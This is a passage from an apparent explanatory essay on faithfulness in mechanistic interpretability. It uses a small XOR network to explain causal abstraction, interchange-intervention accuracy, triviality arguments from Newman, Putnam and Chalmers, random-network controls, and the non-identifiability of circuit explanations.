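The translated value of y agrees with the output of A in all six rows, so A passes. If we use only hidden-layer values that occur on some input, these rows cover every possible experiment, because the hidden layer ends up in one of these six states whether we fix h1, h2, both or neither.

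Without that proviso, A would fail. For instance, replacing h2 with its average, ¼, on the input (1,1) gives a y of 1.5, which translates as "true". But ¼ is above 0, so "AND" is on and A outputs "false". Geiger and colleagues avoid such cases by leaving the alignment undefined for any hidden value that no input produces, which makes it a partial mapping. Interchange interventions use only values that the mapping covers, because they copy them from real runs. So when A passes, we learn nothing about what N does when an experimenter puts in some other number.

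The result also depends on how we translate y. Any threshold from 0 up to, but not including, 1 gives the same table. But we could instead count only y = 1 as "true" and only y = 0 as "false", which looks just as natural given the outputs N normally produces. Then y would have no translation in the three rows that require an intervention. Geiger and colleagues count a missing translation as a failure, so A would fail.

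### Diagram B fails

In diagram B, the box "first only" is on for the input (1,0) and off for (0,1), while "second only" is the other way round. N has the same hidden state, h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, on both inputs. The alignment would have to map this state to "first only" for (1,0) and "second only" for (0,1), which it cannot do because it is a function and gives one result for each state.

No threshold, rotation or other function of the hidden units can recover the values of B's two boxes. Those values depend on which input was on, and N loses that information when it adds its inputs together in the first step. Geiger and colleagues note that, in general, if two inputs produce the same hidden state but need different values in the algorithm, the abstraction does not hold for that alignment.

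Diagram B does describe a different network, one with h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1) and y = h1 + h2. This network has the same wiring as N and gives the same outputs on the four inputs. B passes the test here because h1 is on only for (1,0), h2 is on only for (0,1), and either is enough to turn on the output. Diagram A fails because (0,0) and (1,1) both leave the hidden units at zero, while A requires different hidden states for these inputs. So the test can distinguish two mechanisms that can't be told apart by their outputs or wiring.

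The test works this cleanly here because N discards information. Many networks keep their inputs distinguishable. Gauderis and colleagues, citing Sutter and colleagues, report that any algorithm would fit such a network if the choice of mapping were unrestricted.

### Interchange-intervention accuracy

Requiring perfect agreement is usually too strict for a large network, so researchers measure how often the network and the algorithm agree. An interchange intervention takes a value computed on a source input and copies it into a run on a base input, in both the network and the algorithm. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of these interventions after which the two give the same output.

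N has four possible bases, four possible sources and two hidden units to overwrite, which makes 32 interventions. I worked through them for three diagrams.

| Diagram | Agreement when base and source are the same | Agreement when they differ | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 | 100% |
| B | 8 of 8 | 12 of 24 | 62.5% |
| A with "OR" and "AND" swapped | 8 of 8 | 4 of 24 | 37.5% |

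When the base and the source are the same input, the overwriting changes nothing, so the score only measures whether the outputs match. All three diagrams score perfectly on these eight interventions. B scores no better than chance on the rest, and its overall score looks good only because it includes those eight. The last row shows that this test can detect a kind of error that checking the arrows would miss, since swapping the two labels leaves every arrow correct.

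According to Millière and Buckner, a score of 100 per cent means the algorithm exactly abstracts the network, and a lower score measures how well it approximates the network. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) also describes the score as a graded measure of faithfulness, and credits Wu and colleagues (2023) with making such tests practical for large language models through distributed alignment search.

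The score always depends on the choice of interventions, so Geiger and colleagues include a probability distribution over interventions in the definition. Their more general measure also leaves open how to compare two states and how to summarise the comparisons. An average can hide a rare but serious disagreement that a worst-case measure, which Beckers and colleagues proposed, would expose.

### Matching activations on ordinary inputs

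Explanatory faithfulness, the layer-by-layer match of activations, is based on the idea that a network's learned structure already contains an ideal explanation of its behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "ur-explanation". A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation, so the stages of the researcher's explanation should have identifiable locations in the network.

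With the alignment above, diagram A meets this standard on all four inputs, and B does not. A third diagram, C, also meets it. C has the same middle boxes as A, but its final box is labelled "exactly one of the two boxes is on". The final boxes of A and C agree on all four inputs because "AND" is never on without "OR", so C also matches N's activations at every step.

A and C give different outputs when h1 is 0 and h2 is 1. We can produce this state with an ordinary ablation, by running N on (1,1) and replacing h1 with zero. Exactly one middle box in C is then on, so C outputs "true", but y in N is −2, which translates as "false". C therefore misrepresents how the hidden units combine, and observing N on its four inputs without intervening would not reveal the error.

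Interchange interventions can reveal the error, but only 2 of the 32 do, so C scores almost 94 per cent. A researcher who tried ten interventions at random would miss the error about half the time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would still have grounds to reject C, because they separately require explanations in mechanistic interpretability to be causal. But the layer-by-layer comparison alone does not supply those grounds.

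### Checking a diagram one part at a time

Causal abstraction starts with a candidate algorithm and tests it against the network. Gauderis and colleagues instead start with the network and look for a way to divide it into parts that people can describe. Among descriptions that are faithful enough, they prefer shorter ones. They call this compositional interpretability, because an explanation of the whole should follow from explanations of the parts and how they fit together.

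Their framework separates a model's syntax, meaning its parts and wiring, from its semantics, meaning the functions those parts compute. In N, the syntax includes a part called h2 with arrows from x1 and x2, and the semantics includes its function, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). We can label a part directly, or we can look up the function it computes and describe that. The commuting condition requires both routes to give the same label for every part.

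In the altered version of N, where the bias of h2 is raised to 0, h1 and h2 both compute ReLU(x1 + x2). Someone who labels them by their position in the old drawing would still call one "OR" and the other "AND", but someone who labels them by function has to give both the same label. Because these labels disagree, diagram A fails the condition on the altered network, even though its arrows are still correct.

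Commuting is not enough by itself, because we could label every part "a mathematical function". Both routes would give that label, and nobody would learn anything. Gauderis and colleagues therefore add a stricter condition, compositional faithfulness, under which a label must be detailed enough for us to reconstruct the function it describes. If f is the function a part computes and f* is the function we reconstruct from its label, then every part must satisfy

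d(f, f*) ≤ ε,

where d measures the distance between two functions and ε is the largest error we are willing to accept.

Suppose d is the largest difference between the two functions on the inputs we consider, and we reconstruct "AND" and "OR" as functions that return 1 for true and 0 for false. "AND" then matches h2 exactly, but "OR" is off by 1 on the input (1,1), where h1 is 2. Labeling h1 "number of inputs that are on" would remove this error, but it would keep a distinction that diagram A is meant to drop. So whether A passes depends on how large an error we accept.

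The size of the error also depends on where we measure it. For the final box, the reconstruction is exact in the three hidden states that N reaches by itself. Over all six states in the table, the largest error is 2, which occurs when h1 is 0 and h2 is 1. Gauderis and colleagues allow both choices. Measuring d on ordinary data tests agreement with the model's normal behavior, while measuring it on data from interventions tests causal faithfulness.

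They argue that compositional faithfulness includes both behavioural and explanatory faithfulness, because if we can reconstruct every part, we can combine them to recover the whole. That follows when the error is zero, but if we allow small errors, they can grow as the parts combine. Suppose our reconstruction of h2 is too high by 0.3 on the input (1,0) and everything else is exact. Because y subtracts h2 twice, it falls from 1 to 0.4, below the threshold of 0.5, so the answer is wrong even though every part is within 0.3 of its true value.

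## Why the existence of a mapping is not enough

N discards the information that diagram B needs, but most networks discard much less. A researcher who may choose any mapping can usually find one that works. This worry is almost a century old and arose over claims about the physical world, long before anyone applied it to computers.

### Newman's objection

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that science tells us about the structure of the physical world but not about its intrinsic qualities. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that, on this view, science tells us almost nothing. We can set out his argument as follows:

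1. To say that some things have a certain structure is to say that some relation among them has that structure.
2. Any set of pairs counts as a relation, whether or not anything in nature connects the members of each pair.
3. If there are as many things as there are places in the structure, we can match things with places one to one.
4. We can then call two things related whenever their places are related. By premise 2 this is a genuine relation, and it has the required structure.
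5. So the original claim is true of any things whatsoever, provided there are the right number of them.

For example, we can match five coins with the five units of N and say that one coin "feeds into" another whenever the matching units are connected. The coins then have the same wiring as N, and the same method can give them the wiring of any other five-unit network.

The argument also makes some bad drawings count as correct. Suppose a drawing of N has all six arrows pointing backwards. The arrows exactly match the relation "receives input from" among N's units, so the drawing is correct if any relation may count.

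The argument depends on premise 2. Russell could have allowed only certain relations, such as causal ones, but then he would have been claiming to know more about the world than its structure. He conceded the point in a letter to Newman.

Researchers who study circuits are better placed than Russell because they can inspect the weights. If they stipulate that an arrow means a non-zero weight, they rule out both the coins and the backwards drawing. But an alignment map also specifies which states of the network count as "OR is true", and researchers can still choose those states as freely as they could choose the meaning of the arrows before.

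### Putnam's rock

The philosopher Hilary Putnam used this freedom in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) to argue that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton. Such an automaton has a finite list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the argument with a rock and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B.

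We watch the rock for seven minutes. Putnam assumes that it is never in the same total physical state twice, because the radiation reaching it keeps changing. We call the states it passes through in the first minute s1, those in the second minute s2, and so on up to s7. We then define a as "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and b as "s2, s4 or s6". The rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the automaton goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. With a different grouping, the rock would match a different automaton.

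Diagram A also groups states, since it counts h1 values of both 1 and 2 as "OR is true", so grouping alone is not a reason to reject Putnam's mapping. Chalmers does not object that Putnam's groups are unnatural, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support that objection.

He objects that the mapping must also hold for states and circumstances that did not occur. If the rock were in state a, it would have to go into b, however it got there. But a slightly different environment might have pushed the rock into a state outside the list. The automaton may also have a rule that C leads to D, which never applies during the seven minutes. Putnam's grouping gives the rock no states for C and D, because it matches only one run of the automaton.

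Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count*, a rejoinder to Chalmers, defends only the weaker claim that a physical system can match a single run over a limited time. Such a match is not enough to make a circuit diagram faithful, since diagram C matched N on every ordinary run and still misrepresented it. Causal abstraction partly meets Chalmers's demand because it compares the network and the diagram under interventions.

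However, Chalmers shows that his own demand is easy to satisfy. A rock with a clock (a part that steps reliably through a fixed sequence) and a dial (a part that stays wherever someone sets it) implements every automaton that takes no inputs, including the transitions that never happen. For automata with inputs, the system needs a dial and an "input memory", a part that ends up in a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. It then implements every automaton that has the same input-output behaviour as the system. With these parts, a device that always prints zero would implement an automaton that tests whether a number is prime and prints zero either way.

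Chalmers therefore requires the state of the system to have parts. Each part of the automaton's state must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the system must make the correct transitions for every combination of the parts' values. The regions must be separate because a mapping that derived each part's value from the state of the whole system would lose this structure.

Even these conditions admit some false implementations, in which every part keeps a record of all the others. Chalmers points out that such a system is physically infeasible, because one with three parts would grow by a factor of about 5 × 10⁴⁷ in 100 steps. He suggests also requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but leaves the details open.

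Both loopholes that worried Chalmers exist in neural networks. A layer can retain enough information to identify the input, which makes it an input memory, and an alignment map may use the whole layer to compute the value of each box in the diagram.

### Almost any network, almost any algorithm

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem that makes this worry precise. Their alignment maps convert each layer's activations into new coordinates. A map can be any reversible function, meaning that no two states of a layer get the same coordinates. Each box in the diagram has its own coordinates. To intervene on a box, the experimenter converts the layer's activations into the new coordinates, replaces the box's coordinates with values from another run, converts everything back, and lets the network continue.

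The theorem concerns a network and any algorithm for the same task. It guarantees a map under which the two agree after every interchange intervention, provided that five conditions hold:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could list them, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Every layer is injective: two different inputs never produce the same activations in it.
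3. Every layer is strictly surjective onto the outputs: for each possible output, some setting of the layer's activations makes that output the clear winner, with no ties.
4. The algorithm fits into the network. We can give each of its variables a separate unit, in an order that respects which variables depend on which, and still have at least one unit left over in each layer.
5. The network gives the right output on every input.

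None of these conditions concerns how the network arrives at its answers.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Because the inputs are countable, the experiments can produce only countably many activations in a layer. The real numbers are uncountable, so we can choose coordinates in which each coordinate takes a different value for each of these activations. By condition 2, any one coordinate then identifies the input, so we can assign that coordinate to any box and look up the value that box should have.

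Interventions need a further step, because overwriting one coordinate usually gives a combination that no ordinary run produces, and we have not yet assigned activations to it. We work out what the algorithm would output for that combination, then pick activations from which the network gives the same output. Such activations exist by Condition 3. Small changes to them leave the winning output the same, so there are uncountably many to choose from, and we never have to use the same ones twice.

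Agreement under intervention is therefore no evidence about the network, because we put the algorithm's answers into the map. Sutter and colleagues call this construction "a form of extreme overfitting".

Condition 2 is the most open to doubt, since a ReLU can map many different inputs to zero. But Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights satisfy it with probability one, if we treat activations as exact real numbers. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network, repeated this with ten random seeds, and found no two inputs with the same activations.

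### A difference of 0.01

N violates condition 2 on the inputs (0,1) and (1,0), which is why diagram B fails under every map.

Suppose we increase h1's weight on x2 from 1 to 1.01, so that h1 = ReLU(x1 + 1.01·x2), and change nothing else. The outputs on (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) become 0, 1.01, 1 and 0.01. With the threshold at 0.5, the network still computes exclusive or. But h1 is now 1.01 on (0,1) and 1 on (1,0), so all four inputs have different hidden states.

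This is enough for B to pass. We need two new coordinates, u for the box "first only" and v for "second only", and we count a box as on when its coordinate is 1. Across the four ordinary inputs, u and v each take three values, so interchange interventions can produce nine combinations. The table gives a map that handles all nine.

| u | v | Boxes on in B | Output of B | h1, h2 | y | Input that produces it |
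|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | neither | false | 0, 0 | 0 | (0,0) |
| 1 | 0 | first only | true | 1, 0 | 1 | (1,0) |
| 0 | 1 | second only | true | 1.01, 0 | 1.01 | (0,1) |
| −1 | −1 | neither | false | 2.01, 1 | 0.01 | (1,1) |
| 1 | 1 | both | true | 3, 0 | 3 | none |
| 1 | −1 | first only | true | 4, 0 | 4 | none |
| −1 | 1 | second only | true | 5, 0 | 5 | none |
| 0 | −1 | neither | false | 0, 1 | −2 | none |
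| −1 | 0 | neither | false | 0, 2 | −4 | none |

The first four rows give each ordinary hidden state its own coordinates. For the last five, we chose unused hidden states that give the output B requires. No two rows share a hidden state, so we can extend the map to a reversible one on the whole plane. B then agrees with the network on all 32 interchange interventions, up from 62.5 per cent.

The theorem does not cover this example, because condition 4 requires B to leave hidden units unused, and B uses both. But the construction from the proof still works here.

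The difference of 0.01 does not affect the network's answer. If we overwrite 1.01 with 1 in h1 on the input (0,1), y changes from 1.01 to 1, and the output is still "true". Only our map uses the difference to distinguish the two inputs. Diagram A still passes with the plain thresholds we used before.

Trained networks also seem to have small differences of this kind. Sutter and colleagues trained a network to check whether the vectors in each of two pairs were equal, then measured the smallest distances between its activations. In the third layer, the closest activations for two inputs with the same results on both checks were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest for two inputs that differed on at least one check were about 0.015 apart. The network gave nearly identical activations to inputs that the task didn't require it to distinguish, but a powerful enough map could still separate them.

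### Untrained networks that pass

Even if a theorem proves that a map exists, researchers might never find one by accident. Sutter and colleagues tested whether they would by training three kinds of map. The simplest assigned individual units to each box, the next used linear changes of coordinates such as rotations, and the most powerful used a reversible neural network.

In the experiment with two pairs of vectors, the network had three hidden layers of 16 units. With linear maps, the algorithm that makes both equality checks matched the network well in the early layers and much less well in the third. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. The difference between layers, which could seem to show where the network does the computation, therefore depended on the kind of map used. Even when the network was untrained and had random weights, the most complex map gave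 a match of over 80 per cent.

For some algorithms, training did not find a good map. One algorithm, which copies the first vector and does everything else in the final step, scored around 50 per cent, or about chance, under all three kinds of map. The non-linear map could exceed 99 per cent on its training data with 1,000 examples, but not with 1.28 million. So the theorem can guarantee that a map exists even when training fails to find it.

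Sutter and colleagues found more striking results in Pythia, a family of small language models, which they tested at four sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. In the task, a sentence introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and then says that Kristi gave something to somebody. The model has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm chooses the name using one middle variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA.

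Only the two larger models learned the task, but with non-linear maps, untrained models of all four sizes reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100 per cent. The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every step, including step zero. The theorem does not cover untrained models, because they violate condition 5, so these results suggest that the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

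A perfect score is possible here because accuracy is measured on the output after the intervention, in which the map itself changes the activations. When the base and the source are the same input, a reversible map changes nothing, so the output is the model's own. All three diagrams of N scored perfectly on the eight interventions of this kind. An untrained Pythia model should do badly on them, so reporting them separately would be an easy check. The check would not help with a model that can do the task, and B also passes it.

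### Dead salmon and random controls

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found areas of its brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis had made many comparisons without correcting for how many would succeed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem in a more stubborn form, and cites reports of plausible explanations of random networks from nearly every kind of method, including circuit discovery. Its remedy begins with a control. Researchers apply their whole method to the trained network, then to many copies with the same architecture and random weights. If R is the number of random copies and k is the number that score at least as well as the trained network, then

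p = (1 + k) / (R + 1).

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well. With 20 random copies, p can be as low as 1/21, just under 0.05, so the control need not take much compute. If we tested the untrained Pythia models' perfect scores this way, every random copy would presumably do equally well, and p would be 1.

The paper tries the control on probing classifiers, with 100 random copies each time:

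- Probes on BERT, an older language model, predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing at every layer. But at no layer could the test distinguish the trained model from the random ones.
- Probes for parts of speech also beat a simple baseline, but only the middle layers did significantly better than random networks. Much of the information is already in the encoding of each word, and random layers do not destroy it.
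- Probes for the location of places, on a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, did clearly better on the trained model's final layers than on random ones. The score was already about 0.45 (where 1 is perfect) before the first layer, and fell to about 0.38 after random layers.

So the control separates what a network has learned to compute from what was already available in its input. These experiments did not involve circuits, but the same formula applies when the score is a circuit's faithfulness or a diagram's interchange-intervention accuracy.

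The control tests a diagram together with a way of matching it to a network. If any map were allowed, A would match N no better than it matches many random networks, so it would fail along with B. Passing is also weak evidence, because a diagram can match N better than it matches random networks and still be wrong. The paper calls the control a low bar.

More broadly, it proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations they would consider, and how they measure error. They would then report the remaining error, the uncertainty, and the controls. On this view, interchange-intervention accuracy is one minus the average error when the questions are interchange interventions, and researchers should report it with a margin of error. They could legitimately limit the permitted maps, but should state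 that limit as an assumption.

### Which maps to allow

The strictest option is to match boxes only with individual units. This assumes that each variable has its own units, which is how we set up N. The assumption is often false of larger networks, and this kind of map generally did worst in the experiments by Sutter and colleagues. A researcher who relied on it would probably reject many correct diagrams.

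Most current work allows only linear maps, assuming that networks encode variables along directions in activation space. This restriction is enough to rule out B for the altered N. On the input (0,0), y is 0. Under B, copying "first only" from (1,0) must turn the output on, so it must raise y above 0.5. With any linear map, copying it from (0,1) instead moves y in the same direction and 1.01 times as far, so the output turns on again. But B requires the output to stay off, because "first only" is off for (0,1).

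Some evidence supports the assumption behind linear maps. As the largest Pythia model learned its task, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with its performance, while powerful non-linear maps scored well throughout. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear view, but they cannot justify the intuition formally. However, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even they may learn part of the task.

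Some information does not seem to be encoded linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite work that found the days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers along a helix. Such cases may not rule out linear maps, since a linear map can still pick out the plane that contains a circle. But Sutter and colleagues also cite recurrent networks whose encoding is more deeply non-linear. If a network encodes a variable like that and we allow only linear maps, we could reject the right diagram. Success with linear maps also wouldn't show that networks encode everything linearly, because we would have excluded the alternatives at the start.

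We could instead allow any map and prefer simple ones. A needs only a threshold for each unit, while B needs the nine-row table, so we would prefer A. Simpler maps also became sufficient for Pythia during training, as we would expect if the model was really acquiring the variable. But this approach assumes that what is simple for the network is also simple by our measure, and we have to decide how much more accurate a map must be to justify an extra layer. Researchers working on probes faced the same trade-off and proposed several measures of complexity, without settling on one.

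Fixing the map in advance would remove the problem, since nobody could adjust it to suit the diagram. We can do this for N because we chose its weights and know where its variables are. In a trained network, the researcher is usually still trying to find out where the variables are. A more realistic rule is to fix the kind of map, its size and the layer in advance, and to search only within those limits. The limits still reflect a guess about how the network encodes information, but the researcher makes that guess before seeing the score.

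Testing the map on new inputs is the most promising restriction, because it does not require any particular form of encoding. It does require the network to encode the variable in the same way across the old and new inputs. The map for B fails this test if we let the inputs of the altered N vary slightly. When x1 is 0 and x2 is 1/1.01 (about 0.99), h1 is exactly 1, and the map gives "first only" although only the second input is on. A's thresholds classify this input correctly, and raising the thresholds for h1 and h2 to 0.5 would make them tolerate small changes in either direction.

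How new the test inputs must be depends on the diagram. In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but the names were not, and the untrained models passed. When Sutter and colleagues also changed the names, they could no longer match the untrained 410-million-parameter model to the algorithm. The trained one still reached 100 per cent with a non-linear map and did reasonably well with a linear one. Changing the names was the right test because the algorithm's middle variable is the order of the names, which should not depend on which names are used.

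## When incompatible diagrams pass the same test

Incompatible diagrams may pass the same test even if a researcher fixes the kind of map in advance and tests it on new inputs. This is the problem of non-identifiability. Some diagrams that look incompatible describe the same mechanism in different ways, so we need to set those aside first.

### Harmless differences and real conflicts

We could replace the three boxes of diagram A with a single box labelled "XOR". The new diagram has less detail, but it is true whenever A is, so the two are compatible. We could also relabel the first middle box "neither input is on", count it as true when h1 is 0, and adjust the final box to match. This only swaps the names "true" and "false".

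Two diagrams conflict when they imply different answers to the same question about the network. Diagrams A and C match on all four inputs but imply different behavior for N when h1 is 0 and h2 is 1, so at most one of them can be right.

N is small enough for us to count every reading in which each hidden unit has one cut-off, either side of the cut-off may count as "true", and the final box is any of the 16 logic gates with two inputs. h1 has two useful cut-offs (between 0 and 1, and between 1 and 2) and h2 has one. Each cut-off allows two choices of "true" side, so there are 4 × 2 × 16 = 128 readings. Eight give N's outputs on all four inputs. Four of the eight combine the middle boxes as A does, and four as C does. Interchange interventions rule out the C versions. The remaining four are diagram A with "true" and "false" swapped in one middle box, both or neither, so N has only one surviving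 explanation of this kind.

### Enumerating the explanations of tiny networks

Trained networks tend to have more incompatible diagrams that pass the test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by training very small networks on Boolean functions and trying to find which sequence of logic gates each one implements. The networks were small enough to enumerate every candidate explanation, so the results don't depend on a search method that might have missed some.

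They tried both of the usual orders of work, starting either from a subgraph or from an algorithm. Each order raises two questions:

1. Does only one subgraph reproduce the behaviour?
2. Does a given subgraph have only one interpretation?
3. Does only one algorithm align with the network?
4. Does a given algorithm align with only one part of the network?

The answer to all four questions was no, so two researchers could follow the same procedure correctly and publish explanations that contradict each other.

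We can see how the first question gets the answer no by enlarging N. On its own, N has 64 possible subgraphs, since we can keep or delete each of its six connections, and only the complete network still computes exclusive or. Now suppose we add the two hidden units of the network that diagram B correctly describes, and call the result M:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- h3 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
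- h4 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- y = h1 − 2·h2 + h3 + h4

The outputs on (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are 0, 2, 2 and 0, so M computes exclusive or with the usual threshold of 0.5. Six of the 16 ways to keep or zero the hidden units still give the right answer on every input. The two smallest circuits are {h1, h2}, which works as diagram A describes, and {h3, h4}, which works as diagram B describes. They share no hidden units, and both are perfectly behaviourally faithful.

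The diagrams contradict each other if each comes with the usual claim that nothing it leaves out matters. The table compares their predictions with what M does.

| Input | Unit set to zero | A predicts | B predicts | y in M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | h1 | false | true | 1 (true) |
| (1,0) | h3 | true | false | 1 (true) |
| (1,1) | h2 | true | false | 2 (true) |

Neither diagram gets every row right, because M contains both mechanisms and each diagram omits one. So when two circuits score equally well, the network may be computing the same thing with two mechanisms, in which case it would be a mistake to look for a single correct circuit.

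M has more surviving circuits than N partly because it is wider. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* finds that, in small networks trained on Boolean tasks, larger hidden layers lead to significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity, meaning fewer active parts or connections, correlated only weakly with uniqueness, while task complexity was a strong predictor. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway, with many redundant circuits. Having many circuits seems closer to harmless in that case, since they would differ mostly in parts that the pathway doesn't need.

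### Trying to break a tie

In 2026 another group of researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of two units each to compute exclusive or (XOR), and again found several subcircuits that gave the correct answer on all four inputs. Many of these did not contain one another. Choosing the subcircuit with the fewest connections did not single one out, because some had the same number of connections in different places. The researchers then applied three increasingly demanding kinds of test.

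The researchers first compared the numbers behind the subcircuits' yes-or-no answers, not only the answers themselves. They added a little noise to the inputs, then tried inputs far outside the normal range, such as (0,10). These tests could not clearly separate the two leading subcircuits. In a second network, trained almost without noise, the subcircuits differed more, but one did better with noise and another on distant inputs. Some outperformed the full network. Comparing outputs therefore did not identify a best subcircuit, and the rankings depended on how the researchers had trained the network.

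Next, the researchers intervened on units that the subcircuit shares with the network and checked whether both responded the same way. They also intervened on units outside the subcircuit, which should make no difference if the subcircuit is the whole explanation.

| Units changed | Values within the normal range | Values far outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the subcircuit | One of the two leaders did slightly better | Most subcircuits passed |
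| Outside the subcircuit | Both leaders passed | All subcircuits failed |

Most subcircuits probably passed the extreme test inside the circuit because these units flatten out at large values, so very different interventions have nearly the same effect. On average, one of the leading subcircuits did slightly better than the others under the interventions. The failures outside the circuit are more worrying because they mean that units left out of even the best subcircuit can affect the behaviour.

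The last tests treated the whole subcircuit as one component and mixed a clean run with a corrupted one. They measured whether the subcircuit's clean values could restore the right answer in a corrupted run, and whether its corrupted values could destroy the right answer in a clean run. Several subcircuits got perfect scores on both. The researchers then scored the rest of the network in the same way to see how much the behaviour depended on it. The subcircuit best supported by the earlier interventions came first on both of these measures.

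We can run the first two of these tests on M, with (1,0) as the clean input and (1,1) as the corrupted one. If h1 and h2 keep their clean values and the others take corrupted ones, y is 1, so {h1, h2} is enough to restore the answer. If h1 and h2 take corrupted values and the others stay clean, y is again 1, so {h1, h2} is not necessary. The same is true of {h3, h4}. The results show that there are two circuits but give no basis for choosing between them.

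Even the winning subcircuit was not unique. The researchers had identified it only by its units, and several versions with different connections between those units scored exactly the same. The tests therefore identified the diagram's boxes but not its arrows, and they did not cover its labels.

### Three accounts of how networks multiply permutations

Researchers have also disagreed about labels, even in simple networks. In the best-documented case, the networks have a single hidden layer of ReLU units, and they take two permutations of five objects and output their product. A permutation is a way of rearranging the objects, and the product of two permutations is the rearrangement that results from doing one after the other. There are 120 permutations of five objects, and they form a group, which is roughly a collection of reversible operations that we can combine.

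Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm based on matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Mathematicians can assign a square matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the product. Such an assignment is called a representation. On this account, the network does three things:

1. It looks up the matrices for the two inputs, a and b.
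2. It multiplies them to get the matrix for the product, ab.
3. For each possible answer c, it multiplies the result by the matrix for the reverse of c and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. The sum is greatest when c is ab.

Several kinds of evidence supported the algorithm. Two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the network's 120 output scores, and keeping only that part of the scores reduced the network's errors. The matrices of the product could be extracted from the hidden units. Ablating the parts that the algorithm needs destroyed performance, while ablating the parts that are noise under the algorithm did no harm and often helped.

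Later that year, Stander, Yu and colleagues recreated the same set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and reached what they called "completely different conclusions". The algorithm they describe uses cosets, which are sets of permutations that share a property, such as moving object 1 to position 5. Each hidden unit adds a number that depends on the first permutation to one that depends on the second. For a typical unit, the two numbers cancel if and only if the product has the property. A pair of units with opposite signs can act as a switch that is off when the product has the property and on otherwise. With 25 such switches, one for each combination of object and position, the network can identify the product.

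Part of their account resembles our example. A permutation is odd if it takes an odd number of swaps, and the product of two permutations is odd when exactly one of them is odd, which makes this an exclusive or. Every network that Stander and colleagues trained had at least two units for it. One kind of unit switches on when the first permutation is even and the second is odd, and the other kind switches on when the first is odd and the second is even. Diagram B is wrong about N but would be a good diagram of such a pair.

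*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) describes structure that both teams had missed. The matrices in the network shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves. In the main case, these are five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four-dimensional space, and each hidden unit corresponds to a pair of them. Wu and colleagues proved that a unit's input weights fit this description exactly when they have both properties the earlier teams had observed, one involving matrices and the other cosets. The two observations were therefore compatible. The accounts conflicted over how the units combine, and both were incomplete on that point. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how ReLUs multiply matrices, and Stander and colleagues' description fitted many choices of weights, including some that would not work.

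The new account also explains why, in the earlier results, networks learned one representation much more often than another of the same size. Wu and colleagues point out that the more common one needs only 25 hidden units, because its smallest set of vectors has five members, while the other needs 100 because its smallest set has ten.

To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues tried to turn each one into a proof about the network's accuracy. They built an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculated the margin by which its score for the right answer exceeds its score for any other. They then calculated a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this limit, the real network must also give the right answer. A good explanation should make it possible to prove high accuracy in less time than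 it takes to try every input.

| Method | Mean guaranteed accuracy over 100 networks | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Vector-set explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Coset explanation | 0% | not reported |

The middle figure averages two very different groups of networks. The guarantee was close to 100 per cent for about half of the networks and zero for most of the others. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of these networks did depart from their explanation, for example by lacking units for some of the pairs. A poor guarantee is weaker evidence against an explanation than a good one is for it, because the proof may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions. But this method did uncover errors that interventions had not. When Wu and colleagues repeated the coset study's interventions on a network that could not work by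 cosets, the results were in the same direction as in that study.

Chughtai and colleagues had treated modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, as a special case of their matrix algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) instead finds approximate cosets in trained networks and an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, the remainders of a number from 0 to 14 on division by 3 and by 5 determine the number. When the modulus is prime, as in the work that Chughtai and colleagues built on, there are no useful exact cosets, so a network could use only approximate ones. The matrix and coset descriptions may therefore describe the same mechanism here too. For permutations, the dispute is only partly resolved, because roughly half of the networks still lack a verified explanation.

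### Circuits that change with the data

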